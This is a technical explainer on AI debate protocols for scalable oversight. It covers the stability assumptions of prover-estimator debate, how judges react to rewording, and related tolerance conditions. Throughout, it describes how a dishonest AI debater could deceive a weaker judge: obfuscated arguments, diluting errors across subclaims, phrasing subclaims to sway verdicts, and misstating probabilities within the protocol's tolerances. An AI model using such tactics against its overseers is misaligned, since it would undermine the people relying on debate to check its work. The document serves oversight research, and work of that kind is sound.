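# Checking measured judge sensitivity against the stability assumptions of debate proofs

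## How debate proofs model the judge, and what a rewording experiment measures

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for a person to check directly. Two AI systems argue over whether an answer is correct, and a weaker judge, a person or a smaller model, settles the dispute. The verdict supplies the reward that trains both systems. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, with a proof that assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power. Later papers have proved results for more realistic debaters, and each result depends on assumptions about the judge and the arguments the judge receives. Real judges sometimes change their verdict when someone rewords an argument without changing its content. Do such changes break the proofs?

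Whether a judge's sensitivity to rewording violates a debate proof's stability assumptions depends on what the judge was deciding when the verdict changed, and on what the proof assumes about that decision. Many rewordings don't formally violate the assumptions of the best-known proof, though they can make its conclusion less valuable.

### How a debate reaches something the judge can check

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a large pull request, a set of code changes submitted for review. One AI system writes the code and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function on that input, step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library function, and claims that the library behaves differently. The coder cites the documentation,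 and the reviewer replies that the production server runs a version the documentation does not describe. The judge now only has to look up a version number, and can do that without understanding the pull request.

The proofs model this narrowing as a tree with the main claim at the top. A debater supports that claim with q subclaims, each subclaim splits into q more, and so on for d levels. The width of the debate is q, and its depth is d. The judge directly answers only the questions at the bottom, called leaves. A combining rule turns the answers to the subclaims into the answer to the claim above them. If a trace is right only when every step is right, the rule is a logical AND. If the claim is that most published studies support a drug, the rule is a majority vote. With ten subclaims per claim and three levels, the tree has a thousand leaves, and a single debate visits one.

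This way of splitting claims is vulnerable to the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* after running debates between people on physics questions. A dishonest debater can build an argument that both sides know is wrong, but in which neither can find the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a number that is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the number is composite. The dishonest debater still claims it is prime, splits the range of possible factors into intervals, and asserts that each interval contains no factor. At least one assertion must be false, but to identify it the honest debater would have to factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. An honest debater who picks an interval at random will nearly always pick one where the assertion is true, and lose.

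### The rounds of prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate is designed to get around this. One debater, the prover, splits claims into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them without having to find the flaw. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a forum post on the protocol, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare the estimator to someone reviewing a pull request that puts all its logic in one giant function. The reviewer can reasonably say that the code is probably full of bugs without knowing where they are.

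The debate opens with the prover answering the question yes or no and the estimator giving a probability that the right answer is yes. The prover earns a small initial reward if a random draw from that probability matches its answer. In each round, the prover first declares the estimator's current probability too high, too low or about right, and lists q subclaims. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution over the possible answers to them, which lets it express, for example, that exactly one of them is false. The protocol draws one set of answers from this distribution, applies the combining rule, and compares the result with the estimator's earlier probability for the claim. The prover gains if the two differ in the direction it named and loses if they differ in the other direction. Whatever one debater gains, the other loses. The prover then picks one subclaim, and the next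 round repeats the procedure on the estimator's probability for that subclaim.

In the last round, the judge's answer to the leaf replaces the combining rule's output. Suppose the estimator gives a statement about the library version a probability of 0.7, and the prover says that is too low. The prover gains 0.3 if the judge answers yes and loses 0.7 if the judge answers no.

The prime-number trick fails against these rules. Suppose exactly one of ten intervals contains a factor and nobody knows which. The estimator reports that one interval contains a factor, with a one in ten chance for each. These probabilities are consistent with its opening estimate that the number is composite, so the prover has no inconsistency to exploit. Suppose the prover picks an interval, claims that the estimator's 0.9 for "no factor here" is too low, and submits the interval to the judge. The prover gains 0.1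 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so its average gain is zero.

### Completeness and soundness

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees about this game. One of them, completeness, applies when two conditions hold on nearly all questions. The honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and the combining rule must be ρ-stable, which means roughly that a small chance of error in each subclaim produces at most ρ times that chance of error in the combined answer. The honest prover's expected reward is then at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does.

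Soundness limits the average reward of a prover who answers wrongly. For any prover strategy, some estimator with a bounded amount of extra computation keeps the prover's average reward to at most the share of questions answered correctly times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error term. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 levels of splitting, an honest prover averages at least 1/256. A prover who is right on half the questions averages at most 1/512 plus the error term, which is less than the honest prover's average as long as the error term is small.

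Stability appears among the conditions for completeness only. Without it the protocol may refuse to reward a true answer, but soundness still holds.

### The judge as an oracle

Both guarantees model the judge as an oracle, a function O that takes a question as a string of symbols and returns one bit, yes or no. The debaters can put questions to the oracle but cannot see how it works. According to the forum post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, theorists model the judge this way because human judgement is slow and expensive, and the oracle lets them count how much of it a protocol uses. In the post's example, a researcher writes instructions for a meta-analysis of caffeine and learning in college students, including one to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. No formula determines which flaws are clear, so that step becomes a question to the oracle. The debaters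 predict what a person would say at each such step, and the protocol consults an actual person only where the debaters disagree.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, observe that all earlier theory of debate treats human judgement as this kind of black box. They doubt that anyone could use the known mathematical method to avoid doing so, since it would require something like reading the code that implements a person's judgement.

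An oracle takes a string as input, so two wordings of one question are two different inputs, and the definition allows O to answer them differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also define the correct answer to a leaf as whatever O returns. If a judge says yes to one wording and no to its paraphrase, then in the model the judge has answered two different questions, both correctly.

### Two places where a real judge's sensitivity can enter

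One place is the leaf, where a wording effect violates no premise of the theorem, for the reason just given, but makes the theorem less useful. The theorem guarantees that the prover does best by giving the answer that is correct according to O, so if O depends on phrasing, the correct answer does too. The prover also writes the subclaims and can choose their phrasing. A wording that changes the judge's answer from yes to no moves the final-round payoff by a full unit, compared with a guaranteed average of 1/256 in the example above.

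Charlie Steiner raised a version of this worry in the comments on the 2025 post, imagining judges who always rate claims with negative sentiment as improbable. Irving replied by separating the question of whether the full computation, with every branch expanded and judged, would be safe if it were perturbed from the question of whether training by debate arrives at such a computation. A systematic bias in the judge can make the full computation unsafe even before debate is involved, and Irving called this a big issue. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), which studies verification with a single AI system instead of two debaters, suggests taking the majority answer across several phrasings of the question, or across several people, as a partial remedy. With several phrasings, one odd wording could no longer decide the answer to a leaf.

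The other place is the combining step, where the sources disagree about whether there is a judge at all. In the 2026 paper, the combining rule is a fixed machine, M_D, that takes the original question, the subclaims and a set of answers to the subclaims, and returns a bit. The stability condition concerns what happens when the answers change while the text of the question and subclaims stays fixed, whereas a rewording changes the text and leaves the true answers the same. If the rule is AND or majority vote, it ignores phrasing, so an experimenter can't learn anything about ρ by rewording the subclaims.

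Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, however, replaces the machine with a judge. In each round the judge decides whether the estimator's probabilities for the new subclaims are consistent with its earlier probability for the claim. Suppose the estimator has given 95 per cent to a claim and now gives 90 per cent to each of several pieces of evidence for it. A person's opinion on whether those figures are consistent could well vary with how the prover describes the evidence. In such a debate the judge's habits of inference are the combining rule, and wording effects and instability can both show up in the same verdict.

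The protocol of Li and colleagues, a successor to prover-estimator debate, falls somewhere in between. The parties agree on a simple rule at the start, and the judge answers only the leaf. But the rule must also reject any split of a claim unless the split is plainly valid, and people must be able to verify that validity easily. A debater who proposes a rejected split loses at once. So even with majority vote as the rule, a person may have to decide whether particular papers bear on a particular claim, and phrasing could sway that decision.

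In many practical debates, the judge has a different task. In the 2019 experiments that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup*, the judge ruled on a narrow claim in the final round but also received the text of all the earlier rounds, since the final claims could be unintelligible without it. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how an overseer interprets it. The oracle in the prover-estimator proof, by contrast, receives only the leaf. If an experimenter rewords an opening speech and asks the judge who won the whole debate, the result measures the judge's sensitivity in a task that has no counterpart in that proof.

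### What a rewording experiment measures

A rewording experiment starts from pairs of texts that assert the same thing in different words. The experimenter shows both to a judge, keeps everything else fixed, and records the verdict shift: the change in the verdict, or in the probability of a verdict, that the edit causes. Here is an invented pair, based on the pull request:

- "The production server runs version 2.3 of the parsing library, according to the lock file."
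- "According to the lock file, the parsing library on the production server is at version 2.3."

Changing 2.3 to 2.4 in the second text would be a different kind of edit, because it could make a true statement false.

Suppose a judge sees each text a hundred times, with the lock file attached, and accepts the first text 90 times and the second 70 times. The verdict shift is 20 percentage points. An experimenter who shows each text only once would find this shift harder to detect, because the judge is inconsistent even on the same text. The experiment therefore needs a repeat baseline, which is how often the judge gives different verdicts on two showings of the same text. If the answers are independent and the judge accepts a text with probability p, two showings of that text disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). That gives 18 per cent for the first text and 42 per cent for the second, or 30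 per cent on average. Showing each text once produces a disagreement 34 per cent of the time, only 4 percentage points above that average.

Without a baseline, the 34 per cent flip rate looks like a severe wording effect, but the wording accounts for only 4 points of it. The baseline has to be the average for both texts, since comparing 34 per cent with the first text's 18 would attribute 16 points to the wording. In general, the excess over that average is the square of the shift in probability, here 0.2 × 0.2, so counting flips is a poor way to detect a moderate shift. Running the judge many times on each text and comparing the acceptance rates shows the 20-point shift directly.

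Model judges need this check, as human judges do. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, five calls to a Claude Haiku judge had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is high, but a study of small wording effects would still have to account for the remaining disagreement.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues model the judge as an oracle that is an ordinary function, so it always gives the same answer to the same string. A judge with a repeat baseline above zero departs from this model even without any rewording. Holland and colleagues instead use a stochastic oracle, whose answers are independent random draws even when the same question is repeated. The calculation above makes the same assumption, which would fail for a person who remembers the first showing.

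The hardest requirement may be that the two texts assert the same thing. Debaters in the 2019 experiments had 250 characters for an argument, and Barnes and colleagues found it very difficult to refer precisely to unfamiliar concepts in so little space. Dishonest debaters exploited this by later claiming to have meant whatever suited them. Barnes and Christiano add that some sentences, such as "The King of France is bald", have no clear truth value to preserve, and they changed their debates so that the judge chose the better of two answers instead of ruling on truth. An experimenter who rewords a loose claim may give the judge two different claims without noticing, and any shift in the verdict then reflects a difference in meaning, so someone other than the judge has to check the pairs first.

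## The stability condition in prover-estimator debate

In the prime-number example, an honest estimator protected itself by giving each of ten intervals the same one in ten chance of containing a factor. A dishonest estimator can use the same method against an honest prover. Suppose a coder traces a function in ten steps, gets every step right, and claims that the whole trace is right. The estimator gives this claim a probability of zero and reports that exactly one step is wrong, with a one in ten chance for each. These reports are consistent with each other, so the prover can't earn anything by challenging them, even though the coder's claim is true.

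The estimator is wrong by only 0.1 about any single step. If each step splits into ten smaller ones, the estimator can spread the error across them and be wrong by only 0.01 about each, then by 0.001 after one more split. By the time the judge answers a question, the error in each step is so small that correcting it barely increases the prover's reward. The stability condition limits how quickly an estimator can dilute an error this way.

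### The definition in the July 2026 paper

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define ρ-stability for one split of one claim. Let x be the original question, y the list of q subclaims, and z = (z_1, …, z_q) the correct answers to them, each 0 or 1. Now replace z with a random list of answers, z′, drawn from some joint distribution. The combining rule M_D is ρ-stable at this split if, for every ε > 0, every distribution that satisfies

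P[z′_i ≠ z_i] ≤ ε for each subclaim i

also satisfies

P[M_D(x, y, z′) ≠ M_D(x, y, z)] ≤ ρε.

If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined answer to the parent claim is wrong with probability at most ρε. With ρ = 4, a 1 per cent chance of error in each subclaim can produce at most a 4 per cent chance of error in the parent claim.

The first inequality restricts only each subclaim's marginal probability of error, and leaves open how the errors relate to one another. They may be independent, always occur together, or never occur together, as in the estimator's report that exactly one step is wrong. The rule has to meet the bound for all of these, because the estimator chooses the distribution and may choose the worst one.

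Because the definition also starts from the correct answers, the same combining rule can be stable for one claim and fragile for another, depending on which subclaims are true. The completeness guarantee requires the bound to hold at every split the debate might reach when the honest prover does the splitting. The guarantee doesn't depend on whether a dishonest prover would offer fragile arguments.

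### What the correction changed

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, used a condition called (ε, ρ)-stability. It fixed a single error size ε and limited each subclaim's conditional probability of error, which is the chance that its answer is wrong given the answers to the subclaims before it. It also required ρ to be below 1, so the combined answer had to be more reliable than the answers it came from. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, someone who believes each subclaim with 90 per cent probability should believe the main claim with 95 per cent. The error falls from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, so ρ is 1/2. The authors replaced this definition in July 2026, saying it had left an error in their main theorem.

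Switching from conditional to marginal probabilities makes a large difference even in a tiny example. The example is a majority vote over three true subclaims, with ε = 0.1. If each conditional error is at most 0.1, the estimator does worst by making the errors independent. At least two of the three answers are then wrong 2.8 per cent of the time, so ρ is 0.28. Under the corrected definition, the estimator can pick a random pair of subclaims 15 per cent of the time and get both wrong. Each subclaim belongs to two of the three possible pairs, so it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, which the definition allows. The majority is wrong 15 per cent of the time, so ρ is 1.5. The 2025 condition excluded this strategy, because after one wrong answer the chance that the next is wrong can rise to a half.

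Under the corrected definition, ρ can be below 1 only if the combining rule is uninformative, meaning that no change to the subclaims' answers would affect the combined answer. Otherwise, some set of subclaims' answers, reversed together, reverses the combined answer. If errors reverse that whole set with probability ε and otherwise change nothing, each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε and the combined answer is wrong with probability ε, so ρ is at least 1.

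These changes affect tests designed from the 2025 text. Suppose an experimenter tells a judge that each piece of evidence is 90 per cent reliable, regardless of what the other pieces show, then asks how likely the main claim is and passes the judge if the answer is at least 95 per cent. The judge never sees errors that occur together or exclude one another, which are often the most damaging. The pass mark is also no longer meaningful, because a measured ratio of 3, which would have disqualified an argument in 2025, is now acceptable with a penalty that depends on the depth of the debate.

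The experimenter also cannot reuse an old value of ρ in the new theorem, because ρ has a different role in each proof. The stakes in the debate rise each round by a factor of 4/(ε(1 − ρ)) in the older proof, which is 80 when ε is 0.1 and ρ is 1/2, and by a factor of ρ in the corrected protocol.

### Computing ρ with a linear program

Checking the definition directly would mean considering every error size and every joint distribution. However, ρ-stability is equivalent to a bound on fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from query complexity, the study of how many inputs an algorithm has to read. Li and colleagues build their own protocol on this equivalence. The equivalence also lets us solve one linear program for each split instead of checking every distribution. A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a sum, subject to limits on other sums.

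A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers, reversed together, reverse the combined answer. Give every sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more. Then:

- maximise the sum of all the weights w_B;
- for each subclaim i, keep the sum of w_B over the blocks that contain i at or below 1.

The maximum is the fractional block sensitivity at the correct answers, and it equals the smallest ρ for which the rule is ρ-stable there.

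To see why, let p_B be the probability that a random list of answers reverses exactly the correct answers in B. The combined answer is wrong when B is a sensitive block, so its chance of error is the sum of p_B over the sensitive blocks. For any subclaim, the sum of p_B over the sensitive blocks that contain it is at most ε. Dividing every p_B by ε therefore gives weights that satisfy the linear program's constraints, so the chance of error divided by ε is at most the program's maximum.

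Conversely, if we multiply the best weights by a small ε, treat the results as probabilities, and reverse nothing the rest of the time, the combined error is as large as the bound permits. So one calculation settles the question for every error size. When ρε exceeds 1, the bound holds automatically.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimum. Here the dual assigns each subclaim a weight t_i of zero or more and minimizes the sum of these weights, subject to every sensitive block having a total weight of at least 1. Any permitted set of block weights gives a lower bound on ρ, and any permitted set of subclaim weights gives an upper bound. If the two bounds are equal, their common value is ρ, which makes an answer convenient to check by hand.

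A checker can also use the dual weights to look for mistakes. Suppose someone has given wrong answers to some subclaims, and correcting them would reverse the combined answer. If the checker picks a subclaim at random, in proportion to the dual weights calculated at the answers given, it has a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

### A conjunction and a majority

If a claim is the conjunction (logical AND) of q true subclaims, reversing any single answer makes the claim false, so each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself. Giving each block a weight of 1 stays within the limits and produces a total of q. In the dual, a weight of 1 on each subclaim also produces a total of q, so ρ = q. The coder's ten-step trace therefore has ρ = 10. The estimator in that example used the worst possible distribution, in which one step, chosen at random, is wrong.

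Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most published studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. Suppose 20 of 30 studies support the drug, and the claim needs more than half. Reversing five of the 20 leaves 15, which is not a majority. The estimator does best by choosing those five at random, so when the combined answer is wrong, each supporting study is wrong with probability 1/4. That suggests ρ = 4. The dual confirms this, because giving each supporting study a weight of 1/5 makes the total weight 4, and any sensitive block contains at least five supporting studies, so its weight is at least 1.

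In both cases, and for the other values below, ρ is the number of true subclaims divided by the fewest reversals that would change the result. The last column shows the honest prover's guaranteed average reward, 1/ρ^(d+1), if ρ has the value in that row throughout a debate with three levels of splitting.

| Combining rule and correct answers | Fewest reversals that change the result | ρ | Guaranteed reward |
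|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 3, all true | 2 | 1.5 | about 1/5 |
| Majority of 99, with 66 true | 17 | about 3.9 | about 1/227 |
| Majority of 30, with 20 true | 5 | 4 | 1/256 |
| Conjunction of 10, all true | 1 | 10 | 1/10,000 |
| Majority of 99, with 50 true | 1 | 50 | 1/6,250,000 |

Li and colleagues give the case of 50 papers out of 99. One wrong paper would overturn the majority, so a checker must check all 50. The rule and the total number of papers are the same as in the case with 66, but ρ is about 13 times as large.

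For a fixed rule like these, an experimenter can find ρ from the rule and the correct answers to the subclaims, without testing a judge, though the correct answers may be hard to get. If a judge combines the answers instead, the experimenter also has to find out which reversals change the judge's conclusion. With ten subclaims, there are 1,023 possible sets of answers to reverse.

### How stability secures the honest prover's reward

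The proof of completeness follows the estimator's error down the tree.

The round number k counts down from d at the main claim to 0 at the leaf. The protocol multiplies the gains and losses of round k by 1/ρ^k. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the multipliers are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1, so the stakes grow fourfold with each step towards the judge. The initial reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/256 in this example.

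Let e_k be the estimator's error in round k, the probability it gives to the wrong answer about the claim under discussion. In each round the honest prover offers a correct and stable split. It says that the estimator's probability is too low if the claim is true and too high if false, then picks the subclaim on which the estimator's error is largest. It can do this because the guarantee assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly.

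Let m_k be the chance that a draw from the estimator's joint distribution produces a wrong combined answer. If the claim is true, the estimator gave it a probability of 1 − e_k, and the combined answer is yes with probability 1 − m_k. The difference is e_k − m_k. If the claim is false, the two probabilities are e_k and m_k, and since the prover has named the opposite direction, its gain is again e_k − m_k. So the prover's average gain in round k is

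(e_k − m_k)/ρ^k.

This could be negative, and stability limits how negative. The prover chose the subclaim with the largest error, so no subclaim in the split has an error above e_(k−1), the error that the next round begins with. By stability, m_k is at most ρ times e_(k−1). The average gain in round k is therefore at least

e_k/ρ^k − e_(k−1)/ρ^(k−1).

The next round adds the amount subtracted here, so the intermediate terms cancel when we sum the rounds from d to 1, leaving e_d/ρ^d − e_0. The judge enters the calculation only in the last round, where its answer replaces the combined one. That answer is correct by definition, so the prover gains e_0 and the total becomes e_d/ρ^d.

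The prover also collects the initial reward with probability 1 − e_d, the chance that a draw from the estimator's opening probability gives the right answer. Its overall average is at least

(1 − e_d)/ρ^(d+1) + e_d/ρ^d.

Since ρ is at least 1, the second fraction contributes at least as much to the average per unit of error as the first does per unit of accuracy. So the average is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whether the estimator starts out right, wrong or undecided.

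With ρ = 4 and d = 3, suppose the estimator starts by giving a true claim a probability of zero. If it then gives correct probabilities for the first set of subclaims, the prover gains 1/64 in the first round. If it instead keeps its reports consistent for as long as possible, stability lets it cut its error by at most a factor of four per level, from 1 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64. The prover then gains nothing for three rounds, and 1/64 when the judge answers. Delay doesn't help the estimator, because the stakes grow as fast as stability allows the error to shrink. If the debaters used these same stakes on ten-part conjunctions, the error could fall to 1/1,000 and the guarantee of 1/256 would fail.

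### Why soundness does not need stability

Soundness concerns a prover who may lie, so the proof can't assume anything good about how the prover splits claims. Instead, it shows that a suitable estimator exists for every prover.

The estimator needs probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define this using a family of tests, each a small calculation that may query the prover. A test takes the question, the subclaims, a list of answers and the estimator's probabilities, and returns a number. The probabilities are good enough if every test's average result changes by less than some small δ when answers drawn from the estimator are replaced with the correct ones.

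The proof that such probabilities exist starts with an estimator that treats all possible answers as equally likely. Whenever some test can distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the truth, the proof shifts them in the direction that the test indicates. This must stop after a number of shifts at most proportional to 2^q/δ². Nobody can run the procedure in practice, since every shift requires the true answers. But the finished estimator consists only of the shifts, so the limit on their number also limits how much computation it needs.

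The prover's reward in each round is one of these tests, so replacing the estimator's random answers with the correct ones changes the average reward by less than δ. Given correct answers, the combining rule returns the correct answer to the claim above. The reward then depends only on how well the prover can predict the direction of the estimator's error on that claim, and the same property in the previous round keeps the average reward below δ. The prover therefore gains less than 2δ on average in any round. The initial reward averages at most the share of questions answered correctly times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus δ. A small enough δ brings the sum of these errors down to the theorem's error term η.

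In this argument, ρ is only a number in the payoff rules. Stability describes how wrong answers to some subclaims affect the combined answer, and the proof doesn't depend on this.

Prover-estimator debate assumes that the combining rule is right when every subclaim has the correct answer. This matters in the version by Brown-Cohen and Irving in which a judge combines the answers. A judge who draws the wrong conclusion from entirely correct answers violates this assumption, which both guarantees rely on. This fault is different from overreacting to a few wrong answers, which gives the judge a high ρ and threatens the honest prover's reward. An experimenter who records only how often the judge's conclusion changes may not be able to tell the two faults apart.

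A high ρ also increases the computation the estimator may need for soundness. The error term η has to be small compared with 1/ρ^(d+1), or the upper bound on a dishonest prover's reward could exceed the reward guaranteed to an honest prover. The computation the estimator may need grows with 1/η². With three levels of splitting, going from ρ = 4 to ρ = 10 makes the guaranteed reward about 39 times smaller and multiplies that computation by about 1,500. The bound on the computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten subclaims. A vote over 99 papers in one round may be very stable, but it has far too many subclaims for this theorem to be of practical use.

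Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive a result about training from the two guarantees. They consider equilibria in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds as well as it can. The prover answers nearly all questions correctly in every such equilibrium if, on all but a small share of questions, the honest prover can answer every subclaim and the splits are stable. To guarantee 95 per cent correct answers with ρ = 4 and three levels, each condition can fail on at most one question in 25,600. With ρ = 10, the limit is one in a million.

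### Arguments in which errors accumulate

Much of the reasoning people would want debate to check has the form of a conjunction. A mathematical proof, for example, is valid only if every step is. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Thomas Kwa asked which claims might lack a stable argument, and Beth Barnes pointed to this kind of case. She called the stability definition "pretty strong". As she understood it, the error in a claim had to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims, which excludes any argument where errors can accumulate.

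That was a fair description of the 2025 condition. If two steps each have an independent 10 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong is 19 per cent, which is 1.9 times the chance for each step. The condition required this ratio to be below 1, so even a conjunction of two steps, the shortest possible, failed it.

The corrected definition allows a conjunction of q true subclaims, with ρ = q, but a ρ that large removes most of the benefit. If every split in the tree is a conjunction, ρ^d equals q^d, the number of leaves. For a proof with about a million steps, split in half 20 times, ρ is 2 and the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/2^21, or about one in two million. Someone who checked one step at random would have about a one in a million chance of finding a single flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim a substantial advantage over checking the whole argument only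 when ρ is much smaller than q.

False conjunctions are easier to handle. If exactly one step of a trace is wrong, the only way to make the combined answer wrong is to reverse the answer for that step and leave the others alone, so there is one sensitive block and ρ is 1. An honest reviewer who knows where the error is can follow it down the tree. But the protocol has to fix ρ before anyone knows whether the main claim is true, so the true case determines ρ, and therefore the stakes, for both cases.

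Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid this burden as long as human judgement remains a black box. Suppose a tree has d levels, every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, and each leaf is a different question for the judge. Then the second debater and the judge together need at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions to be right with probability 1 − ε. A three-level tree of ten-part conjunctions has 1,000 leaves, and if all the conjunctions are true, the debater and judge need at least 800 questions to be right 90 per cent of the time.

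Their own protocol comes close to this limit. The first debater splits the claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. The second calculates the fractional block sensitivity at those answers, and the first debater loses at once if it exceeds the agreed ρ. Otherwise the second debater picks a subclaim at random according to the dual weights, and the debate continues there. If the answer at one level is wrong, the answer to the chosen subclaim is also wrong with probability at least 1/ρ. With d levels, a false answer to the main claim therefore loses each run with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, 293 independent runs are enough to catch a false answer 99 per cent of the time. With ρ = 10, it could take about 4,600 runs, which is more work for the judge than answering all thousand leaves.

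This fits Barnes's view, also in the same comment, that stability had to be weighed against compactness (how small the argument is) and that what matters is how quickly exploring the tree produces evidence about which debater is dishonest. The protocol of Li and colleagues guarantees a rate of at least 1/ρ^d. A shallow argument with a fairly high ρ can therefore guarantee a higher rate than a deep one with a low ρ. Two levels at ρ = 6 give 1/36, compared with 1/64 for six levels at ρ = 2.

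Geoffrey Irving replied to Barnes that there are three requirements: stability, compactness, and an honest prover who knows the answers to the subclaims. Without the last requirement, he wrote, a mathematical trick could satisfy stability. The trick rewrites a yes-or-no problem as a polynomial over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. The polynomial's values at many different points all carry information about the original problem, so there is always plenty of independent evidence, but the prover may be unable to compute those values. Irving's point still holds under the corrected definition, because in the completeness proof the prover uses its knowledge of the answers in every round, both to name the direction of the estimator's error and to find the subclaim where the error is largest.

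It is still unclear how often honest arguments are stable. Li and colleagues regard the restriction to stable arguments as natural, since people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgement at each step and would fail if one piece of evidence changed. That seems right for a literature review, where a conclusion that depends on one paper out of 99 deserves little confidence. It is less convincing for the coder's trace, which depends on every step because of how programs work. Barnes thought it easy to find true claims without a compact and stable argument, and cited Paul Christiano's example of a system that learns to translate a language without seeing paired translations, but she allowed that such cases may be rare. She also thought that the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues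 prove that such evidence can make an argument stable.

Barnes had hoped for a protocol that could accept some long, unstable arguments. She wanted an argument to count for more than an obfuscated one of the same shape if the debaters could quickly tell which part would contain any flaw. The corrected definition doesn't make this distinction, because ρ depends on the combining rule and the correct answers, not on what the debaters know. A proof whose every step both debaters can check quickly has the same ρ as an otherwise identical proof they can't check at all. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could lower the cost by using the second debater's ability to solve the same problems as the first.

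## Other tolerance conditions that debate proofs place on the judge

ρ-stability limits how far errors in the estimator's probabilities can spread. It sets no limit on errors by the judge, whose answer to a leaf is correct by definition. Four other conditions are easy to confuse with it, because each also says how much error a protocol can absorb. But they deal with different errors: judges whose answers vary, judges who are consistently wrong about some questions, pieces of evidence that fail together, and people who carry out a check incorrectly.

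### Judges whose answers vary

People may disagree about whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) therefore models the judge as a person picked at random, so each question has a probability of yes instead of one fixed answer. In its protocol, one debater has to write out the whole argument step by step. Prover-estimator debate does not require this.

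For each step that needs human judgement, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes. The debaters then produce a random number that neither can control, and the protocol uses it to turn Alice's probability into a yes or a no. Her opponent, Bob, can stop the debate at any step to dispute her probability. The protocol then puts that one question to many people. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her probability; otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the answer at the end of Alice's argument stands.

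The difficulty is that small errors add up. In an argument with T steps, errors of about 1/T in the individual probabilities can change the final outcome substantially. The proof therefore needs a limit on how strongly the outcome depends on the judge's probabilities. Let M be the full set of instructions that Alice claims to follow, and O the judge. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for any other judge O′,

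max over x of |P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K × max over z of |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|.

Here x is an input to M, z is a question to the judge, and the superscript shows which judge answers. If changing the judge moves the probability of yes by at most one percentage point on every question, the probability that M's final answer is yes moves by less than K percentage points. This holds even if all the judge's probabilities move at once.

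For a given judge, K depends on the instructions. The paper contrasts two ways of summarising a poll: the average answer and the XOR, which records whether the number of yes answers is odd. Suppose a thousand people are all certain to say no. If each person's chance of saying yes rises to 0.1 per cent, the expected average rises by only 0.1 percentage points, but the chance of an odd number of yes answers rises from zero to 43 per cent. The authors doubt that asking for a statistic this fragile is even meaningful.

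For a K-Lipschitz computation, the protocol needs a number of judge queries proportional to K², however long the argument is. Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 if she is honest and her claim is true, and at most 2/5 if her claim is false and Bob is honest. Any computation with T steps is K-Lipschitz for some K proportional to T, so the theorem saves human effort only when K is much smaller than the square root of T.

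The written protocol has very large constants. When Bob disputes a figure, the verifier accepts the figure if it is within 1/(600K) of the share of people who say yes. For K = 1, the tolerance is 0.17 percentage points, and measuring the share that precisely requires about 20 million answers under the protocol. For K = 10, it requires about two billion. The authors also checked the theorem in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, and they recommend the Lean version's constants where the two differ. Better constants wouldn't remove the factor of K², because detecting a difference ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many samples.

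Both guarantees use the Lipschitz condition. An honest Alice can only estimate people's probabilities, so her figures will be slightly off, and the condition keeps these errors from changing the outcome much. It also limits how much a dishonest Alice can gain by misstating every figure by less than the tolerance. Suppose the protocol assumes K = 1, but the claim is that an odd number of those thousand people would say yes. Alice gives each person a 0.1 per cent chance of saying yes. Each figure is within the tolerance, so Bob can't win by disputing one, and Alice wins 43 per cent of the time with a false claim, which is more than the 40 per cent that soundness allows.

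Suppose every split in a tree with d levels is ρ-stable, and the judge's answer to each leaf is wrong with probability at most ε. The error can grow by a factor of at most ρ per level, so the answer to the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρ^d ε. For that claim, ρ^d plays the same role as K in the Lipschitz condition. ρ-stability has to hold at every split because an estimator can introduce errors at any level, whereas the Lipschitz condition only concerns changes in the judge's answers.

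### A judge who is wrong about some questions

The 2024 theorem defines correctness by the judge's probabilities, and the paper leaves open what would happen if the oracle answered some subset of questions incorrectly. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) addresses this case. If people are consistently wrong about a question, polling more people only makes the wrong answer more certain.

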